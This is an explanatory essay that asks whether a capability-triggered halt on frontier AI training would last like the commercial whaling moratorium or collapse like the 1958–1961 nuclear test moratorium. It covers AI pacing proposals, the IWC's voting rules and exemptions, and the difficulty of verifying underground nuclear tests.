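# Would a halt on frontier AI training last like the whaling moratorium or collapse like the 1958–1961 nuclear test moratorium?

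## What is a capability-triggered AI halt, and what would it mean for one to ossify or unravel?

A halt on frontier AI training is a binding or voluntary stop to training AI models beyond a stated limit. People who mean it to be temporary call it a pause. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached so far. Only a few companies train them, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude). On 30 November 2026, the heads of both companies published proposals that would require developers to hold back at certain levels of capability until they could show adequate safeguards. Such a rule could fail by lasting too long or not long enough.

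Each outcome has a historical precedent. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, the body through which governments regulate whaling, voted to pause commercial whaling while its scientists reassessed whale stocks. The pause took effect a few years later and still stands. In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated over a permanent ban. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks.

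A restraint ossifies when it stays in force after the parties have met the conditions for ending it, or after it has served its purpose. It unravels when parties break or leave it before then. Everyone agrees that the test moratorium unravelled. Critics of the whaling ban think it has ossified, but its defenders disagree.

### What a halt would stop

In training, a developer adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model does well on data and tasks. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In later rounds, it practises tasks and gets scores for its attempts. A halt on training would not stop companies from selling finished models or running them for customers. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that if companies stopped building anything more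 powerful tomorrow, people would go on using today's chatbots exactly as before.

A delay on releasing AI models differs from a halt because companies keep developing more capable models internally. Newspapers often report the two together. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* separates limits on what goes into development, such as computing power or the use of AI in AI research, from a requirement that companies hold finished models back for longer safety tests.

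The simplest way to write a halt is as a limit on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that go into a model. For ordinary language models a rule of thumb gives the pretraining total:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters that the model uses on each piece of text and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with 10¹² such parameters and 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens of data takes about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. A compute limit is attractive because developers can do this calculation before training starts, so everyone knows in advance which runs it forbids. The European Union's AI Act already sets a threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, but crossing it brings extra duties and doesn't require anyone to stop. The drawback is that FLOP don't measure a model's ability. As training methods improve, developers get more ability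 out of the same number of operations, so a fixed limit lets through steadily more capable models.

A calendar pause instead fixes the length of the stop. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A more recent plan from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would have the United States and China pause frontier research together for a couple of years; Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* called it "pie-in-the-sky". The parties to a calendar pause know when it should end, whether or not anyone has made AI safer by then.

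### How a capability trigger works

A capability trigger is an ability that brings a halt into force once it is measured in an AI system. Someone first has to name the ability and a test for it, such as whether a model can do a month of AI research without human help or break into a well-defended network. Developers or outside evaluators run the test on each new model, or on snapshots of a model still in training. If a result passes the threshold, an authorized body declares this, and training beyond the limit stops. Training starts again when the parties meet a relaxation condition, which is a stated requirement for loosening or ending the halt.

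Companies have used a weaker version of this for years. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky 2024) describes their "if-then commitments," under which a company will have certain protections in place if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability. Karnofsky concedes that these commitments are often vague and thinly justified, but he thinks that is acceptable because a company can publish an early version, see what goes wrong and revise it, much as it does with its products. That argument is harder to apply to a halt among rivals, because a company revising its own commitment answers mainly to itself. If a party to a halt wants to change the shared threshold just as its own model reaches it, it will look to the others as if it is trying to get out.

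Parties that agree on a trigger must also decide what response it sets off, which need not be a full halt. Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, suggest a milder response in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. If pacing becomes necessary at all, they write, governments should specify thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. Once a company exceeds one, governments should give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into safety work or into spreading the benefits of existing AI.

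One advantage of a trigger over a compute limit or a calendar pause is that it targets the dangerous ability people fear. If that ability never appears, nobody has to stop. But a trigger also has two awkward properties that matter for the comparison with whaling and nuclear tests.

A capability-triggered halt comes late because a test can only find an ability that some model already has, whereas a compute limit can prevent a training run from starting. When the halt begins, at least one developer will probably have a model past the threshold, and the halt will keep its rivals from catching up.

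A capability-triggered halt also has no set end date. If the parties agree on nothing further, a calendar pause usually lapses, but a capability-triggered halt would more likely continue until somebody showed that the relaxation condition had been met. The burden of proof therefore falls on whoever wants to resume. If the condition is vague, or if nobody knows how to meet it, the halt can continue indefinitely without anyone having decided that it should.

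### The proposals of 30 November 2026

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had called in September for companies to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, followed this with an outline for legislation, aimed at companies whose models are at or near the frontier. It rests on five principles, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) covers in full:

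- Companies would assess risks when they start training a new frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside organisations with a government licence, would test and audit the models. Authorities could block a release, an internal use or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.
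- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- For 60 to 90 days at first, a significantly more capable new model could not help to improve its successors. An agency could lengthen this waiting period.
- Authorities could stop the training or deployment of models that reached a given level of capability without safety and security to match.

The last item is effectively a capability trigger. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei considered writing it either as a cap on the computing power that companies devote to making AI more capable or as a ban on passing capability thresholds without safeguards. He prefers the thresholds and would let an agency set them. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project prefers the cap. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland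 also doubts that a well-defined procedure can spare officials contested judgement calls about which models to block, because the science of risk assessment is so immature. He still supports giving the government the power to block models, since the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks on the public's behalf.

The waiting period would slow research without stopping it. Lifland's group modelled a version that started in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in a model, which he calls a generous assumption. Its median estimate was that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, with wide uncertainty on either side.

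Amodei does not regard any of this as a halt. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and his earlier essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) states that pacing "does not mean halting model training". That may well be right for the industry as a whole, but the distinction is less clear for a company that has crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards. It is barred from further training until its safeguards catch up, and how long that takes depends on an unsolved research problem. Amodei believes that AI can be built safely, so he presumably expects the wait to be short, whereas someone who thinks the problem will take decades would read the same clause as a ban.

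OpenAI's statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, appeared the same day and is much less specific. In it, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman ask for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may become relative to people. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system, one that reliably pursues what its makers intend, might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. They propose two principles, which Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes at length. First, the limits should loosen as confidence in safety methods increases and as human abilities grow. Second, a developer should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going past each successive capability threshold.

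Under this plan, the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. OpenAI favours measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Altman himself described the proposal as "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman do not specify where the first limit should sit, who would check that laboratories obey it, or what would happen to one that did not. Amodei does name an enforcer, a government agency with the power to block.

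Neither proposal is law, and no governments have agreed on a halt of this kind. The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to take steps such as publishing safety frameworks or reporting serious incidents, but according to Business Standard, none of them limits how quickly models can improve themselves. The US president opposes both pacing and binding rules, and could veto a federal bill. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster after the November elections. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which he considers pretty hard. There is a plan for a hotline between the United States and China to report AI incidents, but this falls far short of a joint limit on training.

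### Four outcomes

Suppose a halt did come into force. It could end in one of four ways, or sit in one of them for decades.

| Outcome | The rule | The parties |
|---|---|---|
| Lifted on purpose | Ends by decision once the parties meet the relaxation condition | Observe it until then |
| Ossified | Stays in force after they meet the condition, or after it has served its purpose | Cannot agree to end it, or do not try |
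| Unravelled | Collapses before it has served its purpose | Break it or leave it |
| Evaded | Stays formally in force | Some carry on through an exemption, an objection or concealment |

The table has separate columns for the rule and the parties because a party's conduct doesn't always match the status of the rule. Norway objected to the whaling moratorium, so it legally hunts whales commercially while the moratorium stands. Looking at only the rule or only Norway's whalers could give a misleading picture of whether the moratorium has lasted. Parties can also keep restraining themselves after their promise ends. The United States declared itself free to resume nuclear tests from the start of 1960 but held off for another twenty months. Outcomes can overlap as well, because people who think an ossified rule is pointless have a continuing reason to evade it.

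A further complication for AI is that a halt could exist at several levels. Suppose the United States and China agree to stop at some threshold, and Congress writes the American half into law. If a Chinese laboratory then trains past the threshold with its government's approval, China has defected, meaning that it has broken the restraint while others still observe it. The agreement has begun to unravel, but the American statute would still bind OpenAI and Anthropic until Congress or an agency released them. If China had never agreed to stop, there would be no defection, but the American companies would be in much the same position.

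Much of the argument about pausing depends on which of these situations people have in mind. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi reads Amodei's worry about authoritarian states as an objection to an American pause that China does not join, and wishes Amodei would say whether he wants one that includes everybody. Lifland wants the United States to pause first, use the time to negotiate with China, and resume as slowly as it safely can if China is determined to race.

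### Five factors

Five factors may help explain why the whaling moratorium has lasted for decades and the nuclear test moratorium collapsed in under three years. Compliance cost is what a party gives up by observing the restraint, whether in revenue, jobs, knowledge or weapons. Verifiability is how reliably the other parties can tell whether someone is observing the restraint, and how short they can keep the detection lag. That lag is the time from the start of a breach until they know of it and can respond. Security stakes are high when a government believes that the restrained activity affects its survival or its standing against a rival. The payoff from defection is what a party gains by breaking the restraint while others keep to it. Defection is most tempting when the breakout time, from the start of a breach to an advantage that others cannot easily undo, is shorter than the detection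 lag. Domestic coalitions are the groups inside each country, such as companies, ministries, campaigners and voters, that press their government to keep or drop the restraint.

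## Why has the ban on commercial whaling lasted since 1982?

The whaling ban has no expiry date, and the governments that want to end it have never come close to having enough votes. Most other governments give up little or nothing by keeping it. The few that wanted to continue whaling found legal ways to do so, which probably helped the International Whaling Commission avoid a dispute it could have lost.

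### A pause with no end date

In 1972 the United Nations Conference on the Human Environment, in Stockholm, called for a ten-year moratorium on commercial whaling. The International Whaling Commission, which then had 14 member governments, rejected the proposal. According to Gambell's *Whither Whaling?* (1992), an editorial by the Commission's secretary, the members thought it more practical to regulate whaling separately for each species and stock (a group of whales of one species living in a particular area).

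Over the following years the Commission reduced catches and brought in a new procedure for setting them. It rested on the maximum sustainable yield (MSY), the largest number of whales that whalers could take from a stock every year without shrinking it. Each stock has a size at which it yields the most, and the permitted catch depended on how far below that size the stock had fallen:

permitted catch = 0.9 × MSY × (1 − s/10)

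Here s is the shortfall in per cent, from 0 to 10. Whalers could take 90 per cent of the MSY from a stock with no shortfall, 45 per cent from a stock that was 5 per cent short, and nothing from a stock that was 10 per cent short or worse. Counts of whales at sea are not that precise, so scientists who differed slightly over the size of a stock could arrive at very different quotas. The formula is still in the whaling treaty's binding rulebook, the International Whaling Commission's *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, 1946, Schedule* (2019).

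By 1982 supporters of a moratorium had enough votes to pass it. Of the 37 members at that year's meeting of the International Whaling Commission, 25 voted to set commercial catch limits at zero and 7 voted against. In its history of the decision, the commission lists uncertain science and "differing attitudes to the acceptability of whaling" as reasons.

Paragraph 10(e), which the vote added to the Schedule, set commercial catch limits for all whale stocks at zero for the 1985/86 season on the open sea, the 1986 season on the coasts, "and thereafter". The Commission would keep the paragraph under review, "based upon the best scientific advice". By 1990 at the latest, it would assess how the zero limits had affected whale stocks and consider changing the paragraph and setting different limits. Indigenous peoples could continue to hunt for subsistence.

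Many supporters of the moratorium described it as temporary. Morishita (2013), in *The Truth about the Commercial Whaling Moratorium*, quotes meeting records in which the British delegation had in mind "a moratorium and not a permanent ban" in 1981, and Spain called the measure "just a temporary interruption of the activity" in 1982. Morishita is a Japanese government scientist who defends whaling, but the quotations fit the text that the International Whaling Commission adopted.

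The word "thereafter" in the ban worked against the whaling countries because it kept catch limits at zero unless the parties agreed to change them. The Commission had to carry out a review and consider other limits by 1990, but it didn't have to adopt any. The review was unfinished when the deadline passed, so the limits stayed at zero. A capability-triggered AI halt would probably also continue unless the parties agreed to change it.

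### A method for setting safe catches

After the vote, the Commission's Scientific Committee began reviewing whale stocks and decided that it also needed a better way to set quotas. It spent more than eight years developing the Revised Management Procedure (RMP). The old formula had required information that nobody had. The RMP uses records of past catches and survey estimates of whale numbers, and allows for errors in both.

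The scientists tested the procedure with computer simulations. They created an imaginary whale population of known size, set quotas from imperfect data about it, and tracked what happened to the whales. According to Gambell, they wanted the procedure to keep stocks from falling below a chosen level, keep catch limits fairly steady, and give whalers the highest sustainable yield. Morishita adds that the procedure allows for large errors in reported catches and for environmental disasters that kill many whales.

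The result is very cautious. Morishita cites Doug Butterworth, a fisheries scientist on the Committee, as saying that almost all the world's fisheries would have to close if the same method were applied to them. Even so, the method would permit some catches from abundant stocks. Gambell thought modest catches of minke whales, a small species, were sustainable in the Antarctic, where he put their number at three-quarters of a million.

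In 1992 the Scientific Committee unanimously recommended the procedure. The following year the Commission praised the finished work but did not adopt it, and the Committee's chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned. In his resignation letter, which Morishita reprints, Hammond wrote that the Commission's reasons "were nothing to do with science". He asked what the point of a scientific committee was if the Commission treated its unanimous recommendations "with such contempt".

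The Commission did accept the RMP in 1994, but whaling did not resume. The Commission decided that a scheme of inspection and observation had to come first, because calculating safe catches would not stop whalers from exceeding them. Negotiations over this wider package, the Revised Management Scheme, lasted more than a decade. Governments argued over how many international observers to put on ships, how to track vessels, whether to keep a DNA register of every whale killed so that inspectors could check meat on sale, and who would pay.

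In 2004 the Commission's chairman offered a compromise. For an initial period of perhaps five years, countries could whale commercially only in their own waters, with national inspectors and observers and DNA checks on whale products being sold. Some governments found the checks inadequate. Some also objected to any link between completing the scheme and lifting the moratorium, so even perfect inspections would not have satisfied them. By 2006 the working group had reported an impasse, and the Commission planned no formal work on the scheme for the coming year.

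### The votes needed to end the ban

Changing a catch limit requires amending the Schedule, which takes three-quarters of the votes cast. Abstentions don't count, so a proposal needs at least three votes in favour for every vote against. The Commission can also pass resolutions by simple majority (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024*, 2024), but these are not binding.

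| Year | Proposal | For | Against | Needed for a binding change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Zero limits for commercial whaling | 25 | 7 | 24 |
| 2005 | Japan's management scheme, which would have lifted the ban | 23 | 29 | 39 |
| 2006 | Declaration that the ban is "no longer necessary" | 33 | 32 | 49 |
| 2018 | Japan's proposal to allow commercial whaling | 27 | 41 | 51 |
| 2024 | South Atlantic whale sanctuary | 40 | 14 | 41 |

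The moratorium passed with one vote to spare. In 2006, at a meeting in St Kitts and Nevis, the whaling countries and their allies won their only majority of this period. Scoop's *Japan seize majority at whaling commission*, a press release from a coalition of campaigners, called it "a great step backwards". But the declaration they passed was only a resolution. If the same 65 governments had voted the same way on an amendment, it would have fallen 16 votes short of the larger majority it needed.

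The three-quarters rule only partly explains why the ban has survived. Japan's 2018 proposal lost by 41 votes to 27, according to Diário do Nordeste's *Em Florianópolis, proibição mundial da caça comercial de baleias é mantida*, so it would have failed under a simple majority too. The same is true of 2005. The rule mattered more in combination with the default, which keeps the ban in place unless the Commission votes to change it. If the 1982 text had set an expiry date and required three-quarters of the votes to renew the ban, the 41 governments that defended it in 2018 would have been too few to keep it. Commercial whaling would have become legal again even though 60 per cent of the governments voting opposed it.

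The rule also blocks proposals from anti-whaling countries. In 2024 the proposed South Atlantic sanctuary fell one vote short of the majority it needed, with 40 votes for and 14 against according to The Maritime Executive's *IWC Member States Block Plans to Restart Commercial Whaling* (2024). Because each side can block the other's proposals, whatever is already in the Schedule tends to stay there.

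The Commission's latest meeting, in Hobart, Tasmania, in the autumn of 2026, left the ban in place. Antigua and Barbuda submitted a draft resolution that could have led to a return to commercial whaling, co-sponsored by Palau, St Kitts and Nevis, St Lucia and Togo. OceanCare's *IWC70*, a statement from a campaign group, reports that the sponsors had to withdraw it after heavy opposition. Similar drafts in 2022 and 2024 were also withdrawn, according to The St. Kitts and Nevis Observer's *Petition calls on Antigua and Barbuda to support a ban* (2026). The sanctuary proposal failed again, this time by four votes, taz's *„Bittere Bilanz“ für Meeressäuger* (2026) reports.

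### How some countries kept whaling

The whaling treaty lets any member opt out of an amendment by objecting in time. The International Whaling Commission's treaty record, *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention*, lists objections by Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union to paragraph 10(e), which established the moratorium. Peru soon withdrew its objection. The treaty also lets governments issue permits to kill whales for scientific research, and the moratorium did not change that right.

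The International Whaling Commission's *Total catches* shows the effect of both exemptions. The figures below are totals of its entries for commercial and research whaling by member countries, excluding subsistence hunts and illegal catches. Each year's figure includes the Antarctic season that began that year.

| Year | Whales caught under objection | Whales caught under research permits | Total |
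|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 6,176 | 185 | 6,361 |
| 1988 | 0 | 348 | 348 |
| 1993 | 157 | 399 | 556 |
| 1998 | 625 | 490 | 1,115 |
| 2005 | 639 | 1,282 | 1,921 |

Within two years of taking effect, the ban had nearly ended whaling by the countries that had objected to it. Over the next 17 years, the catch rose more than fivefold, even though the rule did not change.

American pressure explains part of the early fall in catches. Under a US law, the Packwood-Magnuson Amendment, a country that undermined the whaling rules stood to lose at least half its fishing allocation in American waters. Japan gave up its objection to the moratorium after the United States threatened its access to those waters, according to Statista's *Whaling no end in sight*. Japan's commercial hunt in the Antarctic took 1,941 minke whales in the 1986/87 season. The next season it caught 273 there under a research permit.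 The threat saved whales, but it also led Japan to switch from the exemption for objectors to the one for research, and by 2005/06 its Antarctic research catch had grown to 866.

Japan killed 17,637 whales under research permits between 1987 and 2019. Other members complained that the programmes were really commercial whaling. Australia challenged the Antarctic programme at the International Court of Justice and won in 2014, when the judges found that Japan had not issued the permits for purposes of scientific research. Japan skipped a season, then resumed with a smaller programme. After its defeat in the 2018 vote, it left the Commission in 2019 and began openly commercial whaling in its own waters. It also stopped hunting in the Antarctic, and Mongabay (2026) suggests that the court's verdict and international pressure may have contributed to this. Since then, according to the Fisheries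 Agency of Japan's *Whaling Affairs*, Japan has calculated its catch limits in line with the Commission's RMP, which the Commission itself has never used to authorise a commercial catch.

Norway never withdrew its objection. It stopped commercial whaling after the 1987 season, ran small research hunts, and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. The Commission passed resolutions in 1995, 1996, 1997 and 1998 calling on Norway to stop, and in the last one it complained that Norway had again raised its quota. Norwegian whalers caught 414 whales in 2024.

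Iceland did not object to the ban in 1982, so the ban applied to it. It left the Commission in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation, a formal statement that it did not accept paragraph 10(e). The Dutch Treaty Database records that Argentina, Mexico and the Netherlands objected to the reservation, and Mexico refused to regard Iceland as a member. Iceland resumed commercial whaling in 2006 anyway. By 9 September 2026, its whalers had caught 80 fin whales that season, out of a quota of 150. The government has since promised a bill in February 2027 to ban whaling permanently. The governing parties have a majority in parliament, according to The Straits Times' *Iceland to propose whaling ban next February, leaving Norway and Japan isolated* (2026).

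Japan, Norway and Iceland together killed more than 44,000 whales between 1986 and August 2024, according to *End Commercial Whaling* (2024), a report by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group. That is a little over 1,100 a year, compared with an average of 29,000 a year in the twentieth century, when whalers killed about 2.9 million. The comparison overstates the ban's effect, because the industry had already shrunk a great deal before 1986, but evasion on this scale has not brought industrial whaling back.

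### Why the ban was cheap to keep

Much of the industry had little left to lose. Mongabay reports that commercial whaling was already declining in the 1970s because whale populations were depleted, and that some national fleets stopped before the ban began. Norway's catch gives a rough idea of how much other countries have given up since. Norwegian whalers can legally hunt minke whales, yet in 2024 they caught just over a third of their quota of 1,157. The government raised the quota to 1,406 for 2025, but the Environmental Investigation Agency expected most of those whales to survive because nobody had an economic reason to catch them. The agency opposes whaling, but the catch figures support its claim. Complying was harder for four Japanese coastal towns, Abashiri, Ayukawa, Wada and Taiji. Japan has asked for a small minke quota for them year after year, and the Commission has refused each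 time.

No government has had to treat whaling as a matter of national survival. The Soviet Union caught 3,028 minke whales in the Antarctic in each of the ban's first two seasons, more than any other country, and then gave up commercial whaling. Russia has kept the Soviet objection to the ban, so it could legally start again, but it has not.

Breaking the ban also brings little gain and gives other countries little reason to follow. When Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993, it gained some meat for its home market, and no other country became weaker or poorer as a result. Iceland waited another 13 years to resume. Exports are difficult because a separate treaty on endangered species bars most international trade in whale products. Norway, Iceland and Japan have exempted themselves from this rule too, but according to the Animal Welfare Institute, another campaign group, Norway can still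 legally trade only with the other two and with countries outside the treaty.

The ban is easier to verify than the Commission's earlier quotas, but detection probably did little to keep it in place, since Norway, Iceland and Japan had legal exemptions and reported what they caught. Whaling ships are hard to hide, their products end up in shops, and campaigners count Iceland's catch during the season. Ships were just as visible under the quotas, yet compliance was poor. In the early 1990s Russian scientists disclosed that Soviet fleets had for decades killed far more whales than they reported. A limit of zero is much easier to police because any commercial catch is a breach.

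Domestic politics also favored the ban in most countries. Morishita calls opposition to whaling "a no-cost position" for governments whose voters dislike whaling and whose economies don't depend on it. He also accuses campaign groups of wanting the dispute to continue because it brings in donations, but this is an opponent's guess at their motives. His point about governments is more persuasive because it explains why ministers with no whaling constituents would avoid a compromise that might anger everyone else. Even in Iceland, only one whaling company remains.

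### Has the ban outlived its purpose?

The whaling countries argue that the Commission has broken a promise. It adopted a temporary measure in 1982 because the science was uncertain. At its request, its scientists then produced an unusually cautious method that would allow catches from some stocks. According to Morishita, the Commission's own website describes only two species of large whale as in danger of extinction, the North Atlantic and North Pacific right whales. He says that each time the whaling countries accepted a condition, their opponents came up with another.

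Defenders of the ban reply that a safe quota protects whales only if whalers keep to it. Gambell reported in 1992 that many governments wanted accurate assessments, reliable monitoring of stocks and verifiable catch reports before they would consider a return to whaling. These were reasonable demands after decades of false reporting. In *Dealing in Whales*, Sidney Holt, a fisheries biologist who campaigned against whaling, blames the failure to use the RMP on governments' inability to agree on how to enforce it. He also expected any profit in the medium term to come from "mining" fin whales as they recovered. If he was right, whalers would have had a strong reason to exceed their quotas. Opponents of whaling accused the whaling countries of resisting international observers and refusing to pay for enforcement.

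In 2010 the Commission's chairman and vice-chairman proposed a compromise. For ten years, the Commission would accept the existing hunts and bring them under its control in return for much smaller catches. Paragraph 10(e) would have stayed in the Schedule. Many anti-whaling governments refused. They may have feared that accepting any commercial whaling would make it respectable again, but their refusal is hard to explain if they cared mainly about how many whales died or how well the hunts were supervised.

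For these governments, the purpose of the ban has changed. Britain wanted a moratorium rather than a permanent ban in 1981, but it now calls on the remaining whaling countries to stop, as Defra's *80th anniversary of International Whaling Commission* restates. If the aim is to end commercial whaling, the ban still serves it. As the conservation measure that the Commission adopted in 1982, the ban seems to have outlasted its purpose for abundant stocks such as some minke whales, but not for the Antarctic blue whale, which was still badly depleted when Morishita wrote. Paragraph 10(e) sets the same limit for every stock, whether abundant or depleted.

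## Why did the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 collapse in 1961?

By 1961 the Soviet Union had more to gain from testing nuclear weapons than from keeping its promise not to, and no treaty prohibited it from testing. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had each announced that they would stop, and each could resume by making another announcement. They spent almost three years negotiating a permanent ban but could not agree on how to check that nobody was testing underground.

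### Three years of promises

Between 1953 and 1958, the three countries carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). In 1954, a 15-megaton American explosion, equal to 15 million tons of TNT, dropped radioactive fallout on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Protests spread, and US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles came to fear that further testing would leave his country morally isolated.

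On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its nuclear tests and called on the other two nuclear powers to do the same. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023) points out that the timing suited Moscow, because the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests and the United States was about to begin one. President Dwight Eisenhower complained to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that the promise came "in bold headlines" while a warning that Soviet tests might resume came "in small type". Eisenhower went ahead with the American series and made it larger, in case he decided to stop testing afterwards.

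On 22 August 1958 Eisenhower offered to suspend testing for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union did the same. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all tested as much as they could before then. The United States held its last test on 30 October, the day before talks on a permanent ban opened in Geneva. The Soviet Union carried out 17 tests in September and October and two more after the deadline, on 1 and 3 November, but Eisenhower did not resume testing in response.

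In August 1959 the United States extended its suspension of testing to the end of the year. The Soviet Union replied that it would not test as long as the Americans and the British did not. At the end of December Eisenhower let the American promise lapse. He declared the United States free to resume tests but said it would voluntarily hold off while the talks went on. In February 1960 France, which had never joined the moratorium, exploded its first nuclear bomb in the Sahara. The British negotiator had asked in 1958 whether a test by a fourth country would end a treaty, but *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) reports that he got no answer.

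The negotiators came closest to a treaty that spring. The United States had proposed banning every test except small underground ones, which were the hardest to identify. The Soviet Union accepted this in March on condition that all three countries also refrain from the small tests for four or five years while scientists worked on better detection. Eisenhower agreed to a shorter pause. That left the length of the pause and the number of inspections to be settled at a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the summit collapsed.

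President John F. Kennedy, who took office in January 1961, offered several concessions, but the Soviet position hardened. In Vienna in June, Khrushchev threatened to cut off Western access to West Berlin, which lay deep inside East Germany. He also refused to allow more than three inspections a year. His government had earlier insisted on keeping a test ban separate from general disarmament, but now wanted a ban only as part of it. Kennedy came home and told congressional leaders that the main question was how to leave the talks "so that the Soviets would seem to be responsible".

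Khrushchev ended the moratorium before Kennedy did. On 30 August 1961 Moscow radio announced that the Soviet Union would resume testing, and on 1 September it did. Two days later Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed a ban on atmospheric tests without international inspection. By 5 September the Soviet Union had carried out its third test, and Kennedy ordered underground tests in response. The first American test took place on 15 September.

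### What seismographs could detect

A nuclear explosion in the air scatters radioactive debris and sends out sound waves that distant instruments can detect. An underground explosion is harder to recognise because it shakes the ground like a small earthquake.

In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to study how to monitor a test ban. This Conference of Experts proposed a worldwide network of about 170 control posts. The experts thought it would detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton, or a thousand tons of TNT, and identify 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. To help tell explosions from earthquakes, the posts would record the first movement of the ground. An explosion should push the ground towards every station, while an earthquake pushes it towards some and pulls it away from others. If the signal was too faint to show which had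 happened, inspectors might have to visit the site. The experts expected 20 to 100 earthquakes a year that seismographs alone could not distinguish from a five-kiloton explosion.

These figures rested on a single underground explosion, an American test of 1.7 kilotons called Rainier. In October 1958 the United States carried out two larger ones, Logan (5 kilotons) and Blanca (19 kilotons), and the results were discouraging in two ways:

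- Underground explosions produced weaker shocks than the experts had assumed. American scientists lowered their estimate of Rainier's seismic magnitude from 4.25 to 4.06. Weak earthquakes are more common than strong ones, so about twice as many natural shocks now resembled an explosion of any given size.
- The first push was harder to read. It had to be three times as strong as the background noise, rather than twice as strong, before anyone could rely on it.

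Together these findings raised the estimated number of unidentifiable earthquakes at least tenfold, to between 200 and 1,000 a year. Without more posts or inspections, the network would be as reliable as promised only for explosions above about 20 kilotons.

American negotiators presented the new data in Geneva on 5 January 1959 but did not propose what to do about it. The Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, accused them of looking for an excuse to send ten times as many inspection teams. James Wadsworth, who led the American delegation, later wrote that the data "spread a pall over the negotiations from which they never completely recovered".

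Worse followed from Edward Teller, the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory and a determined opponent of a test ban. He asked scientists at Livermore and at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to think of ways to cheat. Albert Latter of RAND came up with a convincing one, which was to explode the bomb in a very large underground cavity. Normally an explosion crushes the rock around it. If the cavity is big enough, the pressure on its walls is so low that the rock springs back, and much less energy goes into the shock. Scientists called this decoupling. In July 1959 Eisenhower's science adviser told him that it might weaken the signal 200 times, so that a large test would look like a tiny one:

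100 kilotons ÷ 200 = 0.5 kilotons

Robert Bacher, a physicist who reviewed the idea of hiding tests underground for the government, calculated that a ten-kiloton test would need a cavity of about a million cubic metres. A sphere of that volume is roughly 124 metres across. Bacher thought the scheme impractical but could find nothing wrong with the theory. An American adviser at Geneva reported that Soviet scientists accepted the theory in private but denied it in the formal sessions. Eisenhower concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests".

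### Three inspections or twenty

If a seismograph recorded a suspicious shock, an international team would visit the site to look for signs of an explosion. The Soviet Union at first wanted a veto over each visit. In the spring of 1959 Khrushchev suggested fixing a yearly number of visits instead, so that no visit would need a vote. The two sides argued over the number for four years.

| Date | United States and Britain | Soviet Union |
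|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | 20 a year | 3 |
| Spring 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| Late 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| Early 1963 | 8 to 10, and privately as few as 5 | 2 or 3 |

The number mattered because inspectors could visit only a sample of the suspicious shocks. Suppose there are 100 in a year and five of them are secret tests. If inspectors choose *n* shocks at random and always recognise a test when they see one, their chance of catching at least one is roughly:

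1 − (1 − *n*/100)⁵

That gives 67 per cent for 20 inspections and 14 per cent for three. The real odds would have been lower, since some American scientists doubted that a team would find anything even in the right place. Eisenhower's officials accepted that no system would be perfect and wanted only enough risk of discovery to deter cheating. But a treaty also needed the Senate's consent. In interviews published by the diplomatic oral-history association ADST, James Goodby, an American official who worked on the talks, recalled that a treaty with only three inspections was unlikely to get it.

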